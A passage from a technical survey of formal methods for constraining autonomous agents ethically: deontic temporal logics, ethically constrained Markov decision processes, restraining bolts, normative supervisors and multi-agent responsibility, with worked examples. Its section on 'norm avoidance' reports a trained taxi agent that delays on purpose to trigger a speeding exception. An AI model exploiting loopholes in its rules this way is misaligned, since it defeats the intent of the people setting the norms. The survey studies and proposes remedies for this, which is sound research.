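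Soldà and colleagues also prove that a program can translate a restricted class of such rules, which covers all their examples, into LTL formulas of polynomial size. This largely answers Governatori's remaining objection for that class, because people can state the norms as rules and leave the reasoning about permissions to the translation. Checking whether a set of rules is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete for this class and EXPSPACE-complete in general. Soldà and colleagues left implementing the translation to future work, so there are no experiments on its performance.

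### Fairness axioms for COMPAS and loan decisions

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, evaluate whole systems instead of single actions. They keep the ideal worlds of standard deontic logic and add a timeline, so that O p is true at a given time if p is true in every world that is ideal at that time. One of their axioms is:

ethical(x) → ¬P(x does a ∧ ¬ethical(a))

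Under one axiom, an ethical system is not permitted to perform an unethical action. Under another, ethical(x) → G fair(x), an ethical system is always fair, meaning it does not consider sensitive attributes such as gender when making decisions.

Priya T.V. and Rao used an automated theorem prover to check two classification systems: COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and a loan approval model. Both failed some important fairness and non-discrimination properties and satisfied others. This shows that the method can find faults in systems trained on real data. The verdicts depend on the definition of fairness, however, and they acknowledge that other definitions may be incompatible with theirs.

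The general theorems are less convincing. According to one, a system that is biased in training but keeps learning will eventually lose its bias in use. This follows immediately from an axiom that all systems that keep learning eventually do so. But a system that keeps learning from biased decisions may well stay biased, and no proof from that axiom can rule this out.

Another theorem is supposed to show that ethical systems are never intermittently fair. It requires a system either to be always fair or to satisfy F fair ∧ G(¬fair U fair). But ¬fair U fair is true whenever the system is fair now or later, so the formula means only that fairness keeps recurring. A system that is fair every Monday and biased for the rest of the week satisfies it, even though such a system is intermittently fair.

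The fairness axioms do not use O or P. Priya T.V. and Rao explain that these axioms describe an idealised system that meets its obligations by definition. We can therefore use them to detect when a system stops being ethical, but not to determine what it should do about it. Other projects use the same kind of language for more concrete rules. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) takes obligations and prohibitions from a study's ethics review and data protection assessment and compiles them into constraints that a program can check.

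### Labelling actions before the search

*Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (Ghosh and Smith, 2025) puts the deontic concepts into the model instead of the formulas. Each state can list an obligatory, a permissible and a forbidden action. The algorithm first connects every state to every other. Then, if a state lists a forbidden action, the algorithm replaces all transitions out of that state with a loop, so the system stays there. In this model, "ought" means only that a designer has labelled an action obligatory.

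Their example, adapted from the work on ETHAN, is an uncrewed aircraft that has to avoid obstacles on its way to take-off. It is obliged to move forward into take-off if there is no obstacle, and forbidden to turn right at 100 feet if it meets obstacle 1. They then check six CTL queries with the model checker NuSMV. The first is EF(aircraft_movement = take_off), which means that there is a path on which the aircraft eventually takes off.

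| Query | 3 obstacles | 40 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Can the aircraft take off? | 59.63 ms | 74.39 ms |
| Can it always be moving forward, stopped, turning or taking off? | 59.68 ms | 74.39 ms |
| Can it stop at some point? | 58.09 ms | 73.79 ms |
| Can it reach a distance of 150? | 57.11 ms | 76.06 ms |
| Does it never reach a distance of 250? | 102.28 ms | 115.74 ms |
| Can it meet obstacle 2? | 40.88 ms | 52.31 ms |

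The times grow slowly, but the models are simple, since each extra obstacle adds only a short sequence of states. The queries also have little to do with ethics. None of them includes an obligation, and the take-off query tests only whether the aircraft can take off. To test whether the aircraft always fulfils its obligation, the query would need AF ("on every path, eventually") instead of EF.

### Conflicts, deadlines and repairs

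We can compare the approaches using the care robot that needs a key from a sleeping resident's bedroom. Its duty to respect privacy conflicts with its duty to deliver medicine. If it goes in, it should apologise by noon because it has intruded.

| Approach | Conflicting obligations | Deadline | Duty to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal values with priorities | the ranking decides | written into the formula | written as a separate value |
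| Dominance act utilitarianism | cannot both hold | written into the formula, but the duty may lapse | holds if the best remaining histories include it |
| DeoTEL | can both hold | built in | triggered by the violation |
| Fairness axioms | contradiction | can be written with "until" | none |
| Labelled actions | the prohibition wins | needs extra states | none |

In dominance act utilitarianism, conflicting obligations cannot both hold because there is always at least one optimal action, and no action can guarantee both p and ¬p. If fetching the key and waiting are both optimal, the robot has no obligation to do either. DeoTEL keeps both duties and records which one the robot violates, but it does not help the robot choose. In a planner's trace, every proposition is either true or false, so DeoTEL's condition for allowing a conflict is always met.

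Priya T.V. and Rao's semantics still require an ideal world at every moment, so no model can make two conflicting obligations, or the statements about Smith, true together. Designers who are unsure which treatment suits their norms can try several with LogiKEy, a framework presented in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019). LogiKEy translates different deontic logics into one very expressive logic so that existing theorem provers can test the same norms under each.

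Deadlines are easy to write in any language with "until" or a bounded "eventually", but it is harder to ensure that the duty persists until the deadline. In dominance act utilitarianism, a robot that ought to apologise by noon and puts it off may no longer have that duty an hour later, because some other action has become the only optimal one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the duty does persist if the robot has acted optimally, but in that case its action has already guaranteed the apology. If the robot has not acted optimally, the duty persists only if the designer chooses values that meet an extra condition.

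Engineers who want something more readable can use SLEEC, a rule language described in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024). Its rules have the form "when this happens, do that within a set time", with "unless" for exceptions and "otherwise" for fallbacks. The robot's rule could be "when you intrude, apologise within four hours, otherwise leave a note".

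Dominance act utilitarianism can express a duty to repair a violation with a conditional "ought", which compares only the histories in which the condition is true. Among the histories where the robot intrudes, the best may be those where it also apologises. This avoids the gentle murder paradox, because the duty to apologise given an intrusion does not conflict with the duty not to intrude. But the apology is obligatory only because those histories have high values. If the designer forgot to reward apologies, the robot would have no duty to make them.

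DeoTEL makes the duty to repair depend on the violation itself. If the resident has allowed the robot in, there is no violation and the robot owes no apology, whereas G(intruded → F apologised) would still require one. The duty is also part of the state, so it can survive when the robot makes a new plan, unlike a plain formula about the act of entering.

However, a repeater is either present or absent, so it cannot represent several debts of the same kind. Someone who leaves quarantine on ten days in a month can meet the obligation to pay for all ten with one fine at the end. To count them separately, the logic has to record which deadline and payment belong to each violation. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) proposes to do this with variables that store the time of an event, so that each violation can have its own deadline, repair and punishment.

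## How do the frameworks handle chance and learned behaviour?

Whether a robot owes an apology depends on what has happened, and in most of the frameworks so far its plan settles that in advance. Suppose, however, that people in the hospital step aside only 80% of the time when the robot asks, and otherwise stay where they are. The plan "ask, then move" now has two possible traces:

- With probability 0.8: {blocked} → *ask* → {delayed} → *move* → {delayed, destination}
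- With probability 0.2: {blocked} → *ask* → {blocked, delayed} → *move* → {blocked, delayed}

The value F destination holds on the first trace but fails on the second, so the plan does not simply satisfy or violate it.

### Policies and the probability of satisfying a formula

A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential choices whose outcomes have known probabilities. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and usually a reward for each transition. The agent follows a policy, π, which picks an action for each state, so the agent can react to what has happened.

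The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. To find the probability that a policy satisfies a formula φ, we add up the probabilities of its satisfying traces:

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = Σ P(h), for all traces h of π on which φ holds

We can compare two plans and a policy for a robot that has at most three steps, assuming that each request succeeds or fails independently:

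| Behaviour | F destination | ¬do(move) U ¬blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: ask, move | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Plan: ask, ask, move | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Policy: ask while blocked, otherwise move | 0.96 | 0.992 |

The longer plan arrives as often as the policy, but it asks a second time even if the corridor is already clear, and 4% of the time it drives at someone who has ignored both requests. The policy never drives at anyone, and it violates the second formula only if the person ignores all three requests, which has a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008.

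Without a limit on the number of steps, the policy reaches the destination with probability 1. An endless run in which the person never moves is still possible, so the CTL formula AF destination ("on every path, the robot eventually arrives") is false. A designer who asks for certainty has to specify whether that means arrival with probability 1 or arrival on every path.

Listing traces soon becomes impractical, because two outcomes per step produce over a million traces in twenty steps. A probabilistic model checker can instead pair each state of the MDP with a state of the formula's automaton and calculate the probability of ending in an accepting pair. The pairing also records any history the policy needs, such as whether the robot has already intruded. PRISM, which calculated how often the e-pucks' "humans" fell into the hole, is a model checker of this kind.

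### Strict priority and small risks

The obvious way to extend a value base to chance is to compare the probabilities of satisfying each value, starting at the top level. Suppose a care robot ranks "nobody is injured" above "everyone gets their medicine", and a nurse sometimes delivers the medicine if the robot does not:

| Policy | Nobody injured | Medicine delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the charging dock | 0.999 | 0.10 |
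| Make the round | 0.998 | 0.99 |

Under strict priority the robot stays in its dock, because a difference of 0.001 at the top level overrides any difference below it, even one of 0.89. Probabilities, like other values on a continuous scale, rarely tie exactly, so the lower levels hardly ever matter.

A daily round would cause about one more injury every three years, which is not a trivial risk. But the robot would stay in its dock even if the extra risk were one in a billion. If the two outcomes were weighted instead, the robot would make the round as long as an injury counted for less than 890 times as much as a missed delivery (0.89/0.001). The designer would then at least have to consider how much risk of injury a delivery justifies.

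One reply is to set a threshold. If any policy with at least a 0.995 chance of avoiding injury counts as safe enough, both policies qualify and the robot makes the round. But the robot then has no reason to exceed 0.995, and a policy at 0.9949 fails no matter how much good it would do.

Another reply is to allow a tolerance margin. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, has the agent keep every action whose expected number of violations is within a margin δ of the lowest, then pick the most rewarding. In one example, three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Strict priority selects the first, and a margin of 0.3 selects the second. A margin also helps when the numbers are estimates, since a learning agent may not yet have good evidence that 0.999 is better than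 0.998.

With a margin, an option that the robot does not take can change its choice. Suppose the care robot can also make a faster round, with a 0.997 chance of avoiding injury and a 0.995 chance of delivering the medicine. If the choice is between the two rounds and the margin is 0.001, both are acceptable and the robot makes the faster one. If it can also stay in its dock, the cut-off rises to 0.998, which excludes the faster round, so the robot makes the slower one. If the robot applies the margin at every decision, the concessions can also add up to as much as 0.1 extra violations over a hundred decisions.

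### Ethics as a constraint on policies

In 2021, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, proposed keeping ethics out of the reward altogether. The MDP describes only the task. A separate moral principle, ρ, classifies every policy as moral or immoral, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value among the moral ones:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

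They give three simplified versions of ethical theories:

- **Divine command theory:** no action the policy selects may have any chance of leading to a forbidden state.
- **Prima facie duties:** each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance, τ.
- **Virtue ethics:** in every state, the policy must do something that a moral exemplar did in that state.

A solver handles all three by linear programming. Its variables are the (discounted) numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, and each moral principle becomes a linear condition on them. Under divine command theory, for example, the number must be zero for any action that might lead to a forbidden state.

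Svegliato and colleagues avoid logic because they find it hard to use in complex systems, but their method can handle temporal values. For example, if we pair the MDP with the automaton for G ¬intruded, the forbidden states are the pairs in which the automaton is in its "broken" state.

They tested the method on a simulated self-driving car that crosses a city with a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic on each road. The car can drive at the speed limit, or 10 mph above or below it. They measured the "price of morality", which is the value the car loses by obeying the principle. Since the reward reflects driving time, this is roughly how much longer the trip takes:

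| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Never speed, and slow down in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

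The second and fifth rows are identical, so a command and an example can cause the same loss. The rows for duties show the effect of a tolerance. On one trip with a tolerance of 9, the car keeps to low or normal speed on most roads, but on the first road it sometimes speeds in light traffic and does not slow down in heavy traffic, using some of the penalty that the tolerance allows. A limit on the expected total penalty also permits rare but serious failures, since a 10% chance of a penalty of 30 counts the same as a certain penalty of 3.

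In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed the same requirements in two ways. The car could speed in light traffic or drive at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once in expectation, and it could never speed in heavy traffic. When the experts defined duties and a tolerance, every policy met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. When they adjusted the reward function instead, most policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. Development took an average of 24 minutes with duties and 45 with rewards. The sample was small, and the task suited the duties because "at most once in expectation" is already a limit on an expected total. The study still illustrates how hard it is to express a precise rule through a reward function.

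If no policy satisfies the principle, the method returns nothing and the developers have to revise the model or the ethics. This is most likely under divine command theory, where a single forbidden state rules out every policy if every action has a tiny chance of reaching it.

### Looking back from every outcome

The Multi-Moral MDP of Kolker and colleagues always returns a policy, even when the moral theories it includes favour different ones. It builds on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. Before deciding, we imagine looking back from each possible outcome and ask whether the decision was defensible given what we knew. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research and fails, it has nothing to regret, because the risk was worth taking, but if it makes the beauty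 product, it will regret the missed chance.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Search for the policies that no other policy beats on one moral consideration without doing worse on another.
2. List every trace of these policies, with its probability and its worth under each theory.
3. Look for grounds for regret. A trace of one policy "attacks" a trace of another, under a given theory, if it turned out better and its policy also had the better expectation at the start. The attack fails if a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack.
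4. For each theory, add up the probabilities of a policy's attacked traces. The sum over all theories is the policy's "non-acceptability", and the agent picks the policy with the lowest.

In the example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits for a delivery that will arrive in two hours, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies, and 0.1 that both die. Utilitarianism counts each death as −10, and a second theory of equal rank forbids all stealing.

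| | Wait | Steal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −8.4 | −5 |
| Probability of regret under utilitarianism | 0.84 | 0 |
| Probability of regret under the ban on stealing | 0 | 1 |
| Non-acceptability | 0.84 | 1 |

Stealing has the higher expected utility, so the trace on which both survive attacks every trace on which Hal waits and dies. But Hal breaks the ban on every trace where he steals, so he should wait. Even if waiting meant certain death, the two policies would only tie at 1.

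The paper's printed formula counts every attacking trace separately. Waiting has three traces, and each attacks every trace of the theft, so stealing would score 3. The paper's figure gives 1, which fits its description of non-acceptability as a probability for each theory. The difference would matter in a program, because under the printed formula a designer could change a policy's score just by splitting a rival policy's outcome into several.

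In a larger experiment, the verdict is the opposite. Hal has to survive for 200 minutes, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each ten-minute period without insulin. He can go to Carla's house, with a 20% risk of arrest, then search for the insulin and take it. If the theories are Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, ranked equally, he steals with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban on stealing raises this to 0.237, but he still steals.

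The increase of 0.128 explains the change of verdict. It equals 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, the probability that Hal avoids arrest and survives two steps without insulin. He usually seems to die or be under arrest before he can steal anything, so the ban rarely gives reason for regret. If the ban exempts thieves who compensate their victims, Hal leaves the larger of two sums, which covers the cost 70% of the time, and the score falls to 0.147.

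Ranking the theories brings back the problem of small risks. If Carla's welfare comes first, Hal has to stay at home, because no risk to her is acceptable. Ranking the theories equally does not fully avoid the problem. Under a given theory, only the policy with the higher expected utility can attack, so a difference of 0.001 can reverse the direction of every attack. A trace that is worse by 0.001 also counts as much towards regret as one that is worse because someone dies.

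The planner can also pursue an ordinary goal within a budget. This stops an investment program, for example, from bankrupting its owner by giving to charity. The Hal experiment has 286 combinations of state and time, and each configuration took between 44 and 59 milliseconds on a laptop. The search examined at least 84% of the combinations, so it saved little work. The number of traces can also grow exponentially with the length of the problem. Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

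### Counting harm and grading risk

*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler model that labels each transition by whether it promotes or demotes values such as honesty (positive) or greed (negative). Promoting a negative value causes harm, and demoting it later repairs harm. The agent first minimises harm, then maximises good among the remaining policies.

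Stojanovski and colleagues count a repair for slightly less than the harm it undoes, so that an agent gains nothing by causing harm in order to repair it. In their example, one policy causes two harms and does three goods, a second causes two harms, repairs one and does two goods, and a third causes one harm and does two goods. If a repair cancels 90% of a harm, the harm scores are 2, 1.1 and 1, so the third policy is best and the first is worst, even though it does the most good. When outcomes are uncertain, these scores are expected values, so a tiny difference in expected harm still outweighs any amount of good. All harms in one step count equally, because Stojanovski and colleagues leave a ranking of values to future work.

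Probabilities describe what might happen, but a designer may also be unsure whether a term such as "high risk" applies. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. If "the risk to this patient is high" is true to degree 0.7, the number measures how well "high" describes the risk, not the probability of harm. One set of rules turns facts about the case into a level of ethical risk, and another turns that level into a decision.

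Dyoub and Lisi translate the rules into a Petri net whose places stand for conditions and conclusions and whose transitions stand for rules. A program can then look for missing, redundant, circular or contradictory rules. For example, two rules may together imply that the robot should call a doctor while a third, under the same conditions, implies that it should not. These checks test whether the rules fit together, but not how likely harm is or whether the agent keeps to a temporal value over a whole run.

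### Norms that change the reward

A reinforcement learning agent starts without the transition probabilities. It tries actions, receives a reward after each, and gradually estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. To teach such an agent a temporal norm, a designer can translate the norm into an automaton that follows the trace and adjusts the reward. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues called this device a "restraining bolt" in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2019), after the gadget that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

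Suppose a care robot should apologise whenever it has entered a bedroom uninvited. The automaton has two states, "nothing owed" and "apology owed". Entering uninvited switches it to the second state, and apologising switches it back. The robot earns 10 extra points if nothing is owed at the end of its shift. The robot also observes the automaton's state at every step, because without this the corridor would look the same whether or not the robot had just intruded, and it could not learn to apologise only when it should.

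The bolt rewards compliance but does not guarantee it. The robot learns to apologise if doing so takes time worth 3 points, but not if it means missing deliveries worth 12. A designer who knows the highest possible reward can set a larger bonus, but Alcaraz points out that no fixed penalty is safe if the rewards have no upper limit. Chance weakens the incentive further, because a 0.1% risk of losing 10,000 points is an expected loss of only 10.

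### Supervisors that filter actions

A normative supervisor restricts the agent's options instead of changing its rewards. In the design by Neufeld and colleagues, which Alcaraz describes, the supervisor receives the agent's observations, determines which possible actions are legal, and passes only those to the agent. The agent then picks the one with the highest expected reward.

Like the e-pucks' consequence engine, this supervisor looks only one step ahead, so a legal action can leave the agent with only illegal options. The agent must then break a norm, but it hasn't learned which violation would be least bad, because its estimates cover only rewards.

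Neufeld's later norm-guided agent therefore learns to estimate both the future reward and the future violations for each action. It compares actions by violations first and then by reward, and can accept a small violation now to avoid several later. But it learns the penalty for a violation only by committing one, so it breaks some norms while it is learning.

Alcaraz combines this agent with a panel of simulated stakeholders in a system called π-NoCCHIO. After each action, the stakeholders argue about whether a norm applied. For example, a taxi that stops on the road would normally violate a norm. The simulated taxi company objects that taxis may stop there, and the simulated police reply that this exception does not apply if there is a parking space nearby. If the police win, the agent receives a violation signal of −1, separate from its reward.

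In one example, the taxi can stop for a customer at once, with an expected reward of 100 and one violation, or drive to the parking space at one of three speeds. The expected reward is 40 at 30 km/h and 60 at 50 km/h, both without a violation, and 80 at 70 km/h, with one violation. The taxi drives at 50 km/h, which has the higher reward of the two options without a violation. In a simulated town on a ten-by-ten grid, the agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes. It then earned 77 points without a violation, and the most it could have earned that way was 79.

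### Agents that arrange their own exceptions

In a variant of the taxi test, the speed limit had an exception for taxis that were running late with a passenger in the evening. The trained agent unexpectedly waited until evening to collect its passenger, then drove fast. It earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation.

Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent brings about an exception to a norm and then takes advantage of it. A formula such as G(¬late → ¬speeding) does not prevent this. A taxi that makes itself late on purpose so that it can speed still satisfies the formula, and would pass model checking.

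The proposed remedy separates violation from non-compliance. Speeding when late does not violate the norm, but it still fails to comply with it. The agent also keeps track of its responsibility for exceptions. It is responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some alternative would have. In the fullest version, the agent applies these criteria in order:

1. Commit as few violations as possible.
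2. Avoid non-compliance with norms for whose exceptions it is responsible, unless the exception arose on the way to a legitimate goal that it could reach in full compliance.
3. Reach as many goals as possible.
4. Avoid other non-compliance.
5. Earn as much reward as possible.

In one example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is late. An agent that pursues only reward waits at the stop to collect more passengers and then speeds. Under the new criteria, it leaves on time. The exception in the second criterion covers cases such as a household that uses less shared energy to help its neighbours and thereby gains permission to buy more from the national grid. The household may use this permission because it had a good reason for using less shared energy.

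In six small test cases, the agent that pursued reward alone behaved correctly in one. A version with only the first, second and fifth criteria did so in four, a version without the exception for legitimate goals in five, and the full version in all six. The cases involve no chance, and Alcaraz built them from the same factors as the definition of norm avoidance. The results show that the criteria implement the definition, but they are weak evidence that the agent would resist kinds of loopholes nobody has described.

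### Checking a policy after training

Engineers can also train an agent first and examine its policy afterwards, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They adapt their earlier logic so that an agent's obligations follow from the expected value of its strategies, which suits an MDP better than comparing best and worst cases. One algorithm checks whether the agent has the obligations its designers intended. Another modifies an existing policy until it meets a stated obligation. The designers can see which obligation caused each change, which is harder when they adjust a reward and retrain the agent.

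They demonstrate the algorithms on small grid worlds and on MDPs that approximate the behaviour of neural networks, so the result for a neural network is only as good as the approximation. A related method by Makarova and Abbas, which Alcaraz describes, learns the transition probabilities during training and then searches for a policy that completes the mission while avoiding forbidden states. The method needs enough memory to store every action's possible outcomes, which is unrealistic for many real environments, and it assumes that the norms never conflict.

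### Guarantees and incentives

These methods differ in whether they rule out violations or only make them less attractive:

| Method | What it provides | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | guarantee that the agent never enters them | the model includes every possible transition |
| Duties with a tolerance | guaranteed limit on the expected penalty | the probabilities are accurate |
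| Multi-Moral MDP | the lowest non-acceptability, possibly with violations | the probabilities and the theories |
| Ethical MDP | the least expected harm, possibly above zero | the probabilities and the labels |
| Restraining bolt | encouragement | the size of the rewards |
| Normative supervisor | guarantee of a legal action whenever one exists | the supervisor judges the current state correctly |
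| π-NoCCHIO | encouragement to minimise violations | enough training |
| Checking and modifying a policy | guarantee for the modelled policy | the model matches the trained agent |

A supervisor can also protect people during training, when an agent that learns from violation signals is most dangerous. Alcaraz's taxi chose at least 10% of its actions at random throughout training to keep exploring. Random actions are harmless on a grid but would be dangerous on a street, so such an agent would have to learn in simulation, and what it learned would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

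Errors in the model also affect Svegliato and colleagues' two guarantees differently. Suppose the car incurs penalties only in heavy traffic, and its policy's expected penalty equals the tolerance of 3, assuming traffic is heavy 20% of the time. If the true figure is 30%, the expected penalty rises to about 4.5 and the guarantee fails. A ban on forbidden states would still hold, because it depends only on which transitions are possible. But it would fail if the designers had left out a transition, such as a child running into the road, however unlikely.

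## How should an agent plan when others share responsibility for the outcome?

A Markov decision process can model the actions of a pedestrian or another robot as random, but only if the probability of each action is known. Often it isn't, because the others are choosing their own plans at the same time. A robot may then do its part and still fail to prevent a value from being violated, or do nothing while someone else does what was needed.

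Grandi and colleagues extended their planning framework in 2023 to agents who share responsibility for an outcome. At each step, all the agents act at once. If two of them try to give a proposition different truth values, the proposition keeps its current value. A joint plan lists every agent's actions, so it has a single trace, and the lexicographic orderings apply to it unchanged. An individual plan lists only one agent's actions, so it has many possible traces, depending on what the others do.

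### Sharing toys

The running example is the childcare robot, Rob, with two children and up to four toys. The action Move(*i*, *j*, *A*) moves toy *A* from agent *i* to agent *j*. It fails if *i* does not have the toy, or if someone else tries to move it from *i* at the same time.

AtLeast(*j*, *n*) means that *j* has at least *n* toys. It is a disjunction over all groups of *n* toys, so with four toys AtLeast(Adam, 2) lists six pairs. Exactly(*j*, *n*) is short for AtLeast(*j*, *n*) ∧ ¬AtLeast(*j*, *n* + 1). All three agents share this value base:

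- **Subsistence (level 1):** FG AtLeast(Adam, 1) and FG AtLeast(Beth, 1)
- **Property (level 2):** G ⋀ ¬do(*i*, Move(*j*, *l*, *A*)), where the conjunction covers every toy and every case in which *i* and *j* are different agents
- **Equality (level 3):** FG ⋁ₙ (Exactly(Adam, *n*) ∧ Exactly(Beth, *n*))

The disjunction in the last formula has to start at *n* = 0, or two children with no toys would not count as equal.

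If Rob has two toys, he can give one to each child while the children do nothing, and this joint plan satisfies all four formulas. If he has only one toy, no joint plan satisfies all four. In that case, Rob gives the toy to either child, or keeps it if we swap the priorities of subsistence and equality.

The result also depends on whose actions the planner controls. Suppose Beth starts with both toys. A central planner would have her give one to Adam, which satisfies everything. If Rob plans alone and assumes the children will do nothing, he takes a toy from Beth, because subsistence outranks property.

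### Best cases and worst cases

Rob may have no idea what the children will do. Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare individual plans in that case. Optimistic comparison ranks plans by their best possible outcome, and pessimistic comparison by their worst. Both use the quantitative ordering.

An optimistic Rob doesn't take Beth's toy, because if he waits, Beth might share, and then every value is satisfied. Taking the toy would violate the value of property whatever the children do.

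Pessimistic comparison is no help when Rob starts with all the toys. Whenever he tries to give one away, Adam could grab for the same toy, which blocks the gift and violates property. If Rob does nothing, both children could grab for one toy and block each other. Every plan therefore has the same worst case, in which neither child has a toy and somebody has violated property. (Equality is satisfied, since both children have nothing.)

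Optimistic comparison fails in a different example, where several agents want a bin emptied and any of them could do it. The best case is an empty bin whatever one agent does, so an optimistic agent has no reason to empty it.

These examples illustrate two general results. A domain is resilient if every individual plan is part of some best joint plan. Optimistic comparison then ranks all of an agent's plans equally. A domain is fragile if every individual plan is part of some worst joint plan. Pessimistic comparison then ranks all of an agent's plans equally.

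In both examples, however, the other comparison would break the tie. A pessimistic agent empties the bin, because the worst case of leaving it is a full bin. The harder cases are domains that are both resilient and fragile. Suppose three robots each have one chance to signal an emergency, and a nurse comes only if at least two of them do:

| Number of other robots that signal | This robot signals | This robot stays silent |
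|---|---|---|
| 0 | no nurse | no nurse |
| 1 | nurse comes | no nurse |
| 2 | nurse comes | nurse comes |

Both options have the same best case and the same worst case, although signalling is clearly the better choice.

### Blame and praise before the event

Grandi and colleagues propose that an agent should also consider what it could be blamed for. They call an agent blameworthy for any value that it is causally responsible for violating, and they distinguish two forms of this, both judged before anyone acts:

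- An agent is actively blameworthy under a plan if the plan violates the value whatever the others do, although some joint plan would satisfy it.
- An agent is passively blameworthy under a plan if the others could act in such a way that the plan violates the value but a different plan of the agent's would have satisfied it.

Praise works the same way. An agent is actively praiseworthy if it guarantees that a value is satisfied, and passively praiseworthy if the value is satisfied but the agent could have violated it.

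| Value | Plan | Blameworthy | Praiseworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty bin | leave the bin | passively | no |
| Empty bin | empty the bin | no | actively and passively |
| Property | take someone's toy | actively and passively | no |
| Property | never take a toy | no | passively |

Planning to avoid blame therefore favours emptying the bin and leaving other people's toys alone. It also solves the nurse example, where a silent robot is passively blameworthy because exactly one other robot might signal. A robot that signals is never passively blameworthy, because if the nurse doesn't come despite its signal, she would not have come without it either.

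Comparing two individual plans optimistically or pessimistically is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether an agent is actively or passively blameworthy for a value. Grandi and colleagues do not define a full ranking of plans by blame but point out that any reasonable one would be PSPACE-hard to use.

### Harms that nobody could have prevented alone

Suppose three agents push a car off a cliff, and two would have been enough. No single agent's push guaranteed the outcome, so nobody is actively responsible. If any one of them had stopped, the other two would still have pushed it over, so nobody is passively responsible either. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) calls this a "responsibility gap" and notes that one existing remedy is to hold the group responsible.

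Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, keep responsibility with individuals by adding a third form. An agent is contributively responsible for an outcome if it belongs to a coalition whose actions guaranteed the outcome, and the other members' actions alone would not have guaranteed it. Each agent that pushed the car is contributively responsible, because it forms such a coalition with either of the others. The paper proves that whenever an outcome occurs that was not inevitable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it.

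Agents that share a goal will therefore achieve it without needing to communicate, provided that the goal was possible from the start and each agent chooses a plan under which it could not turn out to be passively responsible for failure. To see why, suppose the goal was possible but failed. Some agent is then contributively responsible, so it belongs to a coalition whose actions guaranteed failure only because that agent took part. The agents outside the coalition could therefore have acted so that this agent's choice decided the outcome. The agent would then have been passively responsible, which contradicts the assumption that its plan ruled this out.

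In the example, two cars meet at a junction. Each can move or wait, and they collide if both move at once. If each avoids any plan that could make it responsible for a collision, both wait and nobody is hurt. The same reasoning works for more than two cars, even though no single car can then guarantee that none collide.

But neither car crosses the junction either. As Parker and colleagues note, a car that never moves is actively responsible for its own failure to cross. We could instead make the goal "both cars cross without a collision", but then the theorem no longer helps. With two time steps, each car has four plans, and any of them could leave it passively responsible for failure. If it moves at the first step, the other might do the same, and if it waits for the second, the other might wait too. The theorem applies only if every agent has a blameless plan, and it doesn't guarantee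 that such plans exist.

Parker and colleagues also outline how to test responsibility with existing planning software. To check whether an agent was passively responsible for an event, a program fixes everyone else's actions and uses a planner to find out whether the agent could have prevented it. Before the event, the others' actions are unknown, so the program gives the planner two copies of the world. The agent follows its intended plan in the first copy and can act differently in the second, while everyone else must act the same way in both. If the planner can find actions that lead to the bad outcome in the first copy but avoid it in the second, the agent risks passive responsibility. This method covers only part of LTLf because PDDL does not allow nested temporal operators. The paper does not include an implementation.

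Both of these tests are NP-complete, whereas the corresponding test in the earlier framework is PSPACE-complete, probably because it considers longer plans. The earlier test takes a limit *k* as input and considers all plans up to that length, which may be exponentially long. Here the alternatives are only as long as the plan being tested.

### Several values at once

An agent with several values may be tempted to shorten the list of violations it could be blamed for, but this can lead to worse conduct. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, give an example with a cleaning robot, Anna, who has five equally important tasks: plants, bins, windows, litter and floor. What she completes depends on which of three things a customer, Ben, does:

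| Anna's strategy | Ben's 1st option | Ben's 2nd option | Ben's 3rd option | Failures she could be blamed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
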